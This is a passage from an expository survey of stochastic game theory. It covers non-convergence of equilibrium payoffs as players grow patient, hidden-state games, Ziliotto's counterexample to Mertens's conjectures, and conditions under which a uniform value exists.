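| Stages of T and L before the switch | Player 1's payoff from k₃ | Player 2's payoff from k₃ | Who would not enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.460 | 0.540 | Player 1 |
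| 13 | 0.487 | 0.513 | Player 1 |
| 14 | 0.512 | 0.488 | Player 2 |
| 15 | 0.537 | 0.463 | Player 2 |

The discount factors at which N = 13 and N = 14 work are about 0.9481 and 0.9517. At any discount factor between these two, player 2 gets nothing in every equilibrium.

Such discount factors are exceptional, but they occur arbitrarily close to one. There are 624 between 0.99 and 0.999, and infinitely many above 0.999. Renault and Ziliotto compare sets of payoffs using the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that any point of either set lies from the other set. The distance between the segment and the single point (1/2, 0) is 1/2. As δ approaches one, the set of equilibrium payoffs keeps switching between the two, so it has no limit.

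A δ drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being one of the exceptional values. The failure of convergence is therefore more of a problem for a theorem about all δ near one than for a prediction at a typical δ.

### What the players receive in the long run

When player 1 chooses B for certain, the equilibrium leads with probability one to a single play that ends in (0, 1)∗. The long-run average payoff is therefore (0, 1), although the discounted payoff is (1/2, 1/2). The players switch after 69 stages in k₃ when δ ≈ 0.99, and after 693 when δ ≈ 0.999. As in the Big Match, half of the discounted weight falls before absorption, but here the time of absorption is fixed in advance, so the difference between the two payoffs does not depend on chance.

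As δ approaches one through the exceptional values, the plan approaches a limiting plan in which the players choose T and L forever in k₃. The long-run average payoff under the limiting plan is (1, 0). The limit of the discounted payoffs differs from both this average and the average on each equilibrium path.

The problem persists when a finite horizon replaces discounting. After the two opening stages, an n-stage game leaves n − 2 stages for k₃, which the players have to divide equally. Renault and Ziliotto find that the equilibrium payoffs form the whole segment when n is even and only (1/2, 0) when n is odd (apart from n = 1, where player 1's choice has no later consequences). With 100 stages, each player can receive everything in 49 of the 98 stages in k₃, but with 101 stages, one player would get 49 and the other 50.

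### Stationary equilibria do converge

If the players use stationary strategies, they cannot count stages in k₃, and (1/2, 0) is the only equilibrium payoff at every δ. Renault and Ziliotto prove more generally that the set of stationary equilibrium payoffs converges in every finite stochastic game. Their argument extends Bewley and Kohlberg's algebraic method from zero-sum games to games with any number of players.

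Let x₍i₎(k) and y₍j₎(k) be the probabilities of the two players' actions in state k, let u₁ be player 1's stage payoff, and let r₁(k) be player 1's equilibrium payoff from that state. Player 1 cannot gain from action i in state k if

Σ₍j₎ y₍j₎(k) [ (1 − δ)u₁(k, i, j) + δ Σ₍k′₎ q(k′ | k, i, j) r₁(k′) ] ≤ r₁(k).

There is one such condition for every state and action, and similar ones for player 2. The probabilities must also add up to 1, and the strategies must give the payoffs r₁ and r₂. There are finitely many conditions, all polynomial in δ, the action probabilities and the payoffs.

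Convergence follows because sets with such a description cannot oscillate forever. By the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem, finitely many polynomial conditions also describe the distance from any fixed payoff vector to the set of stationary equilibrium payoffs at δ, as a function of δ. This function can therefore switch between rising and falling only finitely many times. It is eventually monotone, and since it is also bounded, it converges. This holds for every payoff vector, and nearby vectors have similar distances, so the sets themselves converge. *Triangulation in o-minimal fields with standard part map* (2009) contains a more general result of this kind, which also shows that the limit cannot have more dimensions than the sets that approach it.

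The argument fails for strategies with unlimited memory. The condition "δ^N = 1/2 for some N" covers infinitely many polynomial equations, one of degree N for each N, and has infinitely many isolated solutions. If the players could count only to 1,000 in k₃, the largest exceptional discount factor would be about 0.9993, and above it (1/2, 0) would be the only equilibrium payoff.

So one can choose a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff for each δ so that the chosen payoffs converge as δ approaches 1. But the limit of the stationary payoffs may leave out most of what patient players can achieve. In a repeated game, stationary equilibria only repeat stage-game equilibria. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the stationary equilibrium payoff is therefore (1, 1), although the trigger rule sustains (3, 3).

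### A small tolerance restores the missing equilibria

At δ = 0.95, the plan with N = 14 fails because player 2 can gain by choosing L in k₂, though the gain is only 0.011 when measured from the start of the game. Successive powers of δ near 1/2 differ by about (1 − δ)/2, so at every high δ there is an N for which δ^N is within about (1 − δ)/4 of 1/2. No deviation from the plan with that N gains more than (1 − δ)/4, which is 0.0025 at δ = 0.99 and 0.00025 at δ = 0.999.

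For any ε > 0, the plan is therefore an ε-equilibrium at every δ close enough to one, and player 1 can again mix between T and B in k₁. Every point of the segment is then close to an ε-equilibrium payoff at all high discount factors, including those where the only exact equilibrium payoff is (1/2, 0).

However, the players must choose N to suit δ. If they keep N = 14, player 1's payoff from k₃ is 0.51 at δ = 0.95, 0.13 at 0.99 and 0.01 at 0.999. For any fixed N, this payoff tends to zero as δ approaches 1. If the players never switch, player 2 gets zero instead. In either case, the player left with nothing would prefer not to enter k₃.

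Random switching times do not help. For each player to get a long-run expected payoff of 1/2, they would have to end up in (0, 1)∗ about half the time. If they switch independently with small probabilities p and q at some stage, both switch with probability pq, while exactly one switches with the much larger probability p + q − 2pq. If both probabilities are close to 1, the switch is almost certain and player 1 gets almost nothing. In a uniform ε-equilibrium, player 1 can therefore choose B only with a probability that tends to 0 as ε does. This explains why, as Renault and Ziliotto state, (1/2, 0) is the only uniform equilibrium payoff.

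The same distinction appears in Neyman's work on imprecise time preferences. Under his distance, any two discount factors of at least 0.99 give preferences within 0.01 of each other. The plan with N = 69 is almost exactly in equilibrium at δ = 0.99, but at 0.999 it gives player 1 only 0.067 from k₃, and player 1 would gain about 0.43 by choosing T instead. The equilibrium in which player 1 chooses T at once avoids this problem because its payoffs are (1/2, 0) under every time preference. Neyman's theorem on robust equilibria applies to this game, but it does not imply that every near-equilibrium is robust.

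Suppose the two players discount differently, with a discount factor of 0.94 for player 1 and 0.96 for player 2. No exact root is needed in this case, because any N from 12 to 16 gives each player more than 1/2 from k₃. Both players can get more than 1/2 because the less patient player receives the early payoffs. If player 2 is the less patient one, no N works.

### A coin toss at the right time

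The players could also solve their problem by tossing a public coin when they reach k₃. After heads they play T and L forever, and after tails they switch at once. Each player's expected payoff is 1/2, so at every δ entering k₃ is worthwhile and (1/2, 1/2) is an equilibrium payoff. Because the plan does not depend on δ, the expected long-run average is also (1/2, 1/2).

The coin toss must come after the players have entered. If they saw the result before the game, player 1 would choose T after tails. Private messages before the game do not help either. To avoid a mismatch, both players must know from their messages when to switch. Player 1 would therefore know before choosing B whether the switch would come too early, and player 2 would know before choosing R whether it would come too late.

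The word "sunspot" can refer to signals with either timing. In *Sunspot Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Two-Dimensions Quitting Absorbing Games* (2020), a device sends a public message at every stage, which would be enough here. Neyman uses the word for a single public signal sent before play, which would not be enough.

The players cannot toss the coin themselves, because each has only one action in k₃ that keeps the game going. If an extra stage came before k₃, at which both players received 1/2 and each had two harmless actions, they could toss it themselves, as players can in some quitting games.

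### A game that survives small changes in payoffs

The seven-state game depends on exact payoffs. If (1/2, 0)∗ became (0.49, 0)∗, some N would satisfy both players at every δ above about 0.98. If it became (0.51, 0)∗, no N would satisfy them at any δ. Renault and Ziliotto therefore give another example, with one non-absorbing state, in which small changes to the payoffs do not restore convergence. They allow a range of payoffs, including these:

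| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | (0, 0) | (−5, −5)∗ |
| **M** | (1, 1)∗ | (0, 0)∗ |
| **B** | (−5, −5)∗ | (3, 0)∗ |

The players can end the game at once by playing M and L, with payoffs (1, 1), or B and R, with payoffs (3, 0). They can also play T and L for N stages and then B and R, with payoffs (3δ^N, 0). At δ = 0.95, player 1 gets 1.02 from waiting 21 stages and 0.97 from waiting 22, so player 1 strictly prefers the 21-stage wait to the payoff of 1 from playing M at the first stage, but strictly prefers M to the 22-stage wait.

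If 3δ^N = 1 for some N, player 1 is indifferent between T and M at the first stage and can mix between them. Player 2's payoff can then be anything from 0 to 1, while player 1 gets 1. After the first stage, waiting is strictly better than M because the reward is closer. At all other discount factors, player 2's equilibrium payoff is either 0 or 1. So (1, 1/2) is an equilibrium payoff at some discount factors arbitrarily close to one, while at others the nearest equilibrium payoff is about 1/2 away.

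This example is robust because only player 1 has to be indifferent. All other incentives are strict, so small changes to the game don't reverse them. If the reward were 3.1 instead of 3, the exceptional discount factors would satisfy 3.1δ^N = 1, and there would still be infinitely many of them near one.

A public coin before the game does help here, because the players can use it to choose between two complete equilibria. At δ = 0.95, they can toss it to decide between (1, 1) and the equilibrium with a wait of 21 stages, which gives expected payoffs of about (1.01, 0.5). As δ approaches 1, the expected payoffs from such lotteries come arbitrarily close to every missing point.

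In both examples, the set of equilibrium payoffs always has an empty interior in the plane. Renault and Ziliotto leave open whether the sets would converge if they had a non-empty interior, a condition that many folk theorems impose on the limit set.

### Which outcome should one expect?

Although the equilibrium set of the seven-state game has no limit, Renault and Ziliotto recommend (1/2, 0) as the prediction for extremely patient players. It is the only stationary equilibrium payoff at every δ and the only uniform equilibrium payoff. If one selects an equilibrium payoff for each δ and the selected payoffs converge, their limit must also be (1/2, 0). They add that B is a risky choice for player 1, who can secure 1/2 immediately and has almost no chance of getting more by continuing.

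The payoff (1/2, 1/2) is better for player 2, and player 1 loses nothing by accepting it at the exceptional discount factors and almost nothing at other high ones. But player 1 would have to rely on both players knowing δ and counting to the same N, and would gain nothing by taking that risk. The recommendation is therefore convincing when the players share a discount factor and cannot toss a coin in k₃. They must also observe the state, because no selection of equilibrium payoffs converges in Renault and Ziliotto's example with unobserved states.

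## Hidden states: payoffs that never settle as patience grows

In all the games so far, the players knew the current state. In what Renault and Ziliotto call a hidden stochastic game, the players see only each other's actions and a public signal after each stage. The signal may give them some information about the new state. For example, two firms pumping oil from the same field may see how much each extracts without knowing how much is left. A single decision-maker still has a well-defined long-run value in this setting, but with two players, even the value of a zero-sum game can fail to converge as δ approaches one.

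### A shared belief in place of the state

The players start with the same probabilities for the first state and then observe the same actions and signals, so they always hold the same belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state. They can compute it by Bayes' rule without knowing each other's strategies, because it depends only on past actions and signals.

Suppose the state is either dangerous or safe, and each stage of waiting produces one of two signals, quiet or alarm, with these probabilities:

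| State now | Quiet, and dangerous next | Quiet, and safe next | Alarm, and dangerous next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Safe | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Let the current probability of danger be 1/4. A quiet signal has probability 1/2 in either state. A quiet signal followed by a dangerous state has probability 1/4 · 1/4 = 1/16, so the probability of danger after a quiet signal is (1/16)/(1/2) = 1/8. Each quiet signal halves the probability of danger, and each alarm resets it to 1.

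The belief can serve as the state of a new game, which the players observe. In the zero-sum case, the new game has the same discounted and n-stage values as the old one. But it has infinitely many states (here 1, 1/2, 1/4, …), so the theorems of Bewley and Kohlberg and of Mertens and Neyman do not apply.

### One decision-maker

Lehrer and Sorin gave an example with one player and infinitely many observed states in which the discounted values and the n-stage values converge to different limits. When the states are instead beliefs about finitely many hidden states, and there are finitely many actions and signals, both limits exist and are equal. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille proved this in 2002 in *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*. They also proved that for every ε > 0, a single strategy is within ε of optimal for all δ close enough to one and for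 all long enough horizons.

The proof relies on payoffs varying continuously with the belief. Under a fixed strategy, changing the initial belief changes the expected average over any stretch of stages by at most the total change in the probabilities. Rosenberg and colleagues take the best plans for longer and longer horizons. If a plan averages v over n stages, there is a stage N, no later than 1 + (1 − ε)n, such that the average from N to every later stage up to n is at least v − ε. Because the set of beliefs is compact, they can build a single strategy from the stretches that begin at these stages N.

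Their example of what can go wrong is like a machine that starts out broken. At each stage, the player either repairs it or runs it. A repair pays 0 and fixes a broken machine with probability 1/2. Running it pays 1 if it works and 0 if it does not, but the player never sees the payoff or the state. After N repairs, the machine is still broken with probability 2^(−N), so repairing N times and then running it for ever has the discounted payoff

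(1 − λ)^N (1 − 2^(−N)).

The best number of repairs, N, is 6 at δ = 0.99, with a payoff of 0.927, and 9 at δ = 0.999, with a payoff of 0.989. The best payoff tends to 1 as δ approaches 1, but no strategy is exactly optimal for all small λ, because a player who stops after N repairs loses 2^(−N) for ever, and a sufficiently patient player would repair once more.

A player can still get a long-run average of 1 by continuing to make repairs but less and less often, for example at stages 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The machine almost surely works eventually, and the share of stages spent on repairs tends to zero. After 10,000 stages, the expected average is about 0.99. This strategy is not exactly optimal either, because a patient player would gain by moving some repair one stage earlier.

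For the general case, Rosenberg and colleagues construct a randomised strategy and guarantee its expected average payoff. They left open whether a deterministic strategy could do as well. Venel and Ziliotto (2015), in *Pathwise uniform value in gambling houses and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, show why a guarantee on the expected average is weak. Suppose a player can choose a payoff of 0 or 1 at each stage, and divides the game into blocks that begin at stages 3, 15, 255, 65,535 and so on, where each start is roughly the square of the one before. In each block, the player chooses 0 throughout with probability 0.05 and 1 throughout otherwise.

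The expected average stays near 0.95. But almost every play contains infinitely many blocks of zeros, each far longer than all the stages before it combined. If the payoffs from stage 255 to stage 65,534 are all zero, the average payoff through stage 65,534 is below 0.004. The lower long-run average is therefore almost surely 0.

Venel and Ziliotto prove that with finitely many hidden states and signals, for every ε > 0 there is a deterministic plan whose expected lower long-run average, E[lim inf ḡₙ], is within ε of the limit value. By Fatou's lemma, the same plan does nearly as well at all sufficiently long horizons. So the player does not need to randomise to get this close. A randomised strategy is equivalent to a lottery over deterministic plans, and for a single criterion some plan in the lottery does at least as well as the lottery. That argument alone would allow a different plan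 for each horizon, whereas the theorem gives one plan for all long horizons. *History-dependent evaluations in POMDPs* (2020) unifies several results on such one-player problems and extends them to limsup payoffs.

### Mertens's conjectures and a counterexample

In 1986, Mertens stated two conjectures about finite two-player zero-sum games with any pattern of signals, public or private:

- The discounted values and the n-stage values converge to the same limit.
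- If player 1 observes everything that player 2 observes, player 1 can secure this limit in all long games.

Researchers proved the two conjectures for many classes of games over the next decades. Ziliotto (2013), in *Zero-sum repeated games*, then disproved both with a single hidden stochastic game with seven states and two actions per player. All signals are public, so player 1 observes everything player 2 observes. Only one player's action matters at each stage, and both players always know the current payoff.

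The game has two sides. Player 1 receives 0 on player 1's side and 1 on player 2's side, and each player decides when to leave their own side. A player can wait, with the signals described above, or jump. A jump from a safe state moves the game to a dangerous state on the other side. A jump from a dangerous state ends the game with the worst outcome for the player who jumped, 0∗ for player 1 and 1∗ for player 2.

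Waiting makes the jump safer only slowly. The risk falls to 2^(−n) only after n quiet signals in a row, which takes 2^(n+1) − 2 stages on average. Reaching a risk of 1/64 takes 126 stages on average, and reaching 1/128 takes 254.

A player who waits to jump until the risk of a permanent loss is r loses about r to that risk. The wait lasts about 2/r stages, so the player also loses about 2λ/r to discounting. The total loss, r + 2λ/r, is smallest at r = √(2λ), where it is 2√(2λ). Jumping at twice or half this risk raises it to 2.5√(2λ).

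Let c₁ and c₂ be the two players' costs, and let v be the value when the game has just arrived on player 2's side. Player 1 receives 1 except in the share 1 − c₂ that player 2 manages to carry to the other side, and keeps a share 1 − c₁ of the value of returning. So

v = c₂ + (1 − c₂)(1 − c₁)v, which gives v = c₂/(c₁ + c₂ − c₁c₂).

For small costs, this is close to c₂/(c₁ + c₂). Each player wants the lowest possible cost whatever the other does, so each player's best waiting time depends only on λ.

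The players differ in one respect. On player 2's side, an extra state makes the risk fall only after every second quiet signal, and then by a factor of 4. Player 1 can choose any of the risks 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, but player 2 only 1/4, 1/16, 1/64, …. Whether this matters depends on λ:

| Discount rate λ | Ideal risk √(2λ) | Player 1's best risk | Player 2's best risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8,192 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 1/64 | 0.508 |
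| 1/32,768 | 1/128 | 1/128 | 1/256 | 0.559 |
| 1/131,072 | 1/256 | 1/256 | 1/256 | 0.502 |
| 1/524,288 | 1/512 | 1/512 | 1/1,024 | 0.556 |

When both players can take the ideal risk, their costs are equal and the value tends to 1/2. When only player 1 can, the value tends to 2.5/(2 + 2.5) = 5/9. Discount rates of both kinds occur arbitrarily close to zero, so the value has no limit as the discount rate tends to zero. A uniform value would have to equal that limit, so the game has no uniform value.

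For each fixed λ, the realised average does settle, because optimal play almost surely ends in 0∗ or 1∗. When both players take the ideal risk r, absorption takes about 1/r visits of about 2/r stages each, or about 1/λ stages in all. As in the Big Match, the time to absorption grows in proportion to the players' horizon, and the long-run average can be far from the discounted payoff. At λ = 1/32,768, player 2 takes half of player 1's risk at each jump, so the game ends in 1∗ with probability about 1/3, although its discounted value is 0.559.

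Ziliotto also shows that the n-stage values can fail to converge as n grows. If the risk falls in larger steps, by a factor of 2^k for player 1 and 2^(2k) for player 2, the discounted value oscillates between 1/2 and a level that tends to 1 as k grows. It moves between these extremes so slowly that the n-stage values follow it and have no limit either. According to Renault's *Limit value in stochastic games* (2021), Ziliotto later proved that in general stochastic games the n-stage values converge uniformly if and only if the discounted values do.

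The public signals are not essential. In another version, the players see only each other's actions, and each has two ways to wait. As in some quitting games, these choices can replace a public coin toss. A match has the same effect as a quiet signal, and a mismatch has the same effect as an alarm.

### The same trouble with observed states

The discounted values can also fail to converge when the players see the state but have infinitely many actions, as in Vigeral's 2013 game. Ziliotto relates the simpler game of this kind, in which players choose numbers α and β, to the game with hidden states. A player who chooses x waits about 1/x stages to switch sides and runs a risk of about x. Choosing x replaces waiting for the belief to improve, and one player's options again have gaps.

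Renault suggests that "nasty cycles" cause the zero-sum counterexamples. The players keep returning to the same choice, so a small disadvantage at each visit adds up to a fixed difference in the value. He points to positive results for games in which the influence of the starting state fades and for games without cycles.

### Equilibrium payoffs that jump between two squares

Renault and Ziliotto use the same mechanism to build a non-zero-sum game in which different groups of discount factors have no equilibrium payoffs in common.

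They first widen the swings of the zero-sum game. A quiet signal now has a small probability and reduces the risk by the same factor, which may differ between the players. Suppose the factor is 10,000 for player 1 and 1,000,000 for player 2. The ideal risk is now about √λ. At λ = 10^(−8) it is 10^(−4), which player 1 can choose, while player 2's best available risk is 100 times too small and costs about 50 times as much. The value is 0.98. At λ = 10^(−12) the ideal risk suits player 2 instead, and the value is 0.02. The pattern repeats each time λ shrinks by a factor of 10^24. (Their own proof uses factors n and n + 1 for large n, which slowly move in and out of step.)

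In the final game, each player chooses between A and B at the first stage. If v is player 1's value in the zero-sum game, the choices lead to these payoffs:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | (0.3, 0.3)∗ | zero-sum game with roles reversed: 1 − v, v |
| **B** | zero-sum game: v, 1 − v | (0.7, 0.7)∗ |

When v is below 0.3, A is better for each player whatever the other chooses. Both then get 0.3, as in a prisoner's dilemma. When v is above 0.3, B is better for each player, and both get 0.7.

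At every stage, each player also decides whether to add 0.05 to the other's payoff or subtract 0.05 from it. This doesn't affect the player's own payoff, so any pattern of these choices is compatible with equilibrium. As a result, the equilibrium payoffs fill the square [0.25, 0.35]² for some discount factors arbitrarily close to one, and [0.65, 0.75]² for others. The complete game has 13 states and four actions for each player.

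The gifts are too small to reverse the first choice. To keep all payoffs between 0 and 1, Renault and Ziliotto rescale the zero-sum payoffs to between 0.05 and 0.95, which turns a value of 0.02 into about 0.07. Player 2 can then secure at least 0.93 − 0.05 = 0.88 in the zero-sum game. The players' payoffs sum to at most 1.1 per stage, so player 1 gets at most about 0.22 in equilibrium after choosing B against A, while choosing A gives at least 0.25.

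The same margin rules out a uniform equilibrium payoff. In a uniform ε-equilibrium, each player's probability of choosing A at the first stage must be the same for all small λ. In the first group of discount factors, choosing B loses an amount that does not shrink with λ, so each player must choose A with probability close to 1 if ε is small. In the second group, each must choose B with probability close to 1, so no single profile meets both requirements.

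This failure is more serious than the one in Renault and Ziliotto's seven-state game, where a small tolerance for unused gains restored the missing equilibria and the stationary equilibrium payoffs converged. Here, even strategies that depend only on the current belief give the same two squares. Adding a mediator who sends private messages during play does not change the squares, and small changes in the payoffs do not bring them together. Renault and Ziliotto conclude that there seems to be no reasonable answer to what extremely patient players would receive.

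### When beliefs forget where they started

*Approximating the Uniform Value in Hidden Stochastic Games with Doeblin Condition* (Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues, 2026) identifies a class of zero-sum games in which these problems disappear, by adapting a classic condition on Markov chains. For every ε > 0, there must be a number of stages m and a probability p > 0 such that, under every pair of strategies and from every initial belief, the belief after m stages is within ε of a target belief with probability at least p. The target may depend on the strategies but not on the initial belief.

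For example, suppose there are two states, good and bad, and no signals. Suppose also that, whatever the players do, the probability that the next state is good changes by at most 1/2 when the current state is good rather than bad. Each stage then at least halves the distance between any two beliefs. This distance, measured as the sum of the absolute differences in probability, is at most 2 at the start and below 0.01 after eight stages. Ziliotto's game violates the condition because a belief that puts probability 1 on 0∗ never approaches one that puts probability 1 on 1∗.

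The condition restores the uniform value by allowing a finite approximation. Chatterjee and colleagues round the beliefs to a fine grid and include recent actions and signals in each state of the new game. This produces an ordinary stochastic game with finitely many observed states, so the Mertens–Neyman theorem applies.

In a general hidden game, rounding errors could accumulate over a long horizon. Here, Chatterjee and colleagues divide time into blocks and compare the two games block by block. In the first part of each block, the two beliefs get repeated chances to come close. With p = 0.1, for example, 44 independent chances would all fail with probability below 1%. Once the beliefs are close, the same strategies give nearly the same expected payoff in both games over the much longer second part. The average payoffs therefore stay close at every long horizon. As the grid becomes finer,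 the uniform values of the finite games converge to the uniform value of the hidden game, which is the same for every initial belief.

If one can compute m and p for each ε, the proof gives an algorithm that approximates the value to any accuracy. But no algorithm can decide, for every game in the class, whether the value is above a given number.

| Zero-sum or one-player games | Uniform value | Approximation by an algorithm | Exact comparison with a given number |
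|---|---|---|---|
| Finitely many observed states | always exists | possible | possible |
| One player, hidden states | always exists | impossible in general | impossible in general |
| Two players, hidden states, Doeblin condition | always exists | possible if m and p are computable | impossible in general |
| Two players, hidden states, no further condition | may not exist | impossible in general | impossible in general |

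Madani and co-authors proved the impossibility of approximation in the second row, and their result holds even when the player receives no signals. The value can therefore exist even when it is impossible to compute, even roughly.

The Doeblin condition is easiest to check when every combination of next state and signal has positive probability, whatever the current state and actions. More generally, it is enough that every long enough sequence of actions and signals leaves a positive probability of moving from any state to any other. In games without signals, it is also enough that the influence of the initial belief fades under every sequence of actions, as in the example with good and bad states. This last condition is harder to extend to games with signals. Chatterjee and colleagues modify Ziliotto's construction to produce a game that satisfies one natural extension but has no uniform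 value.
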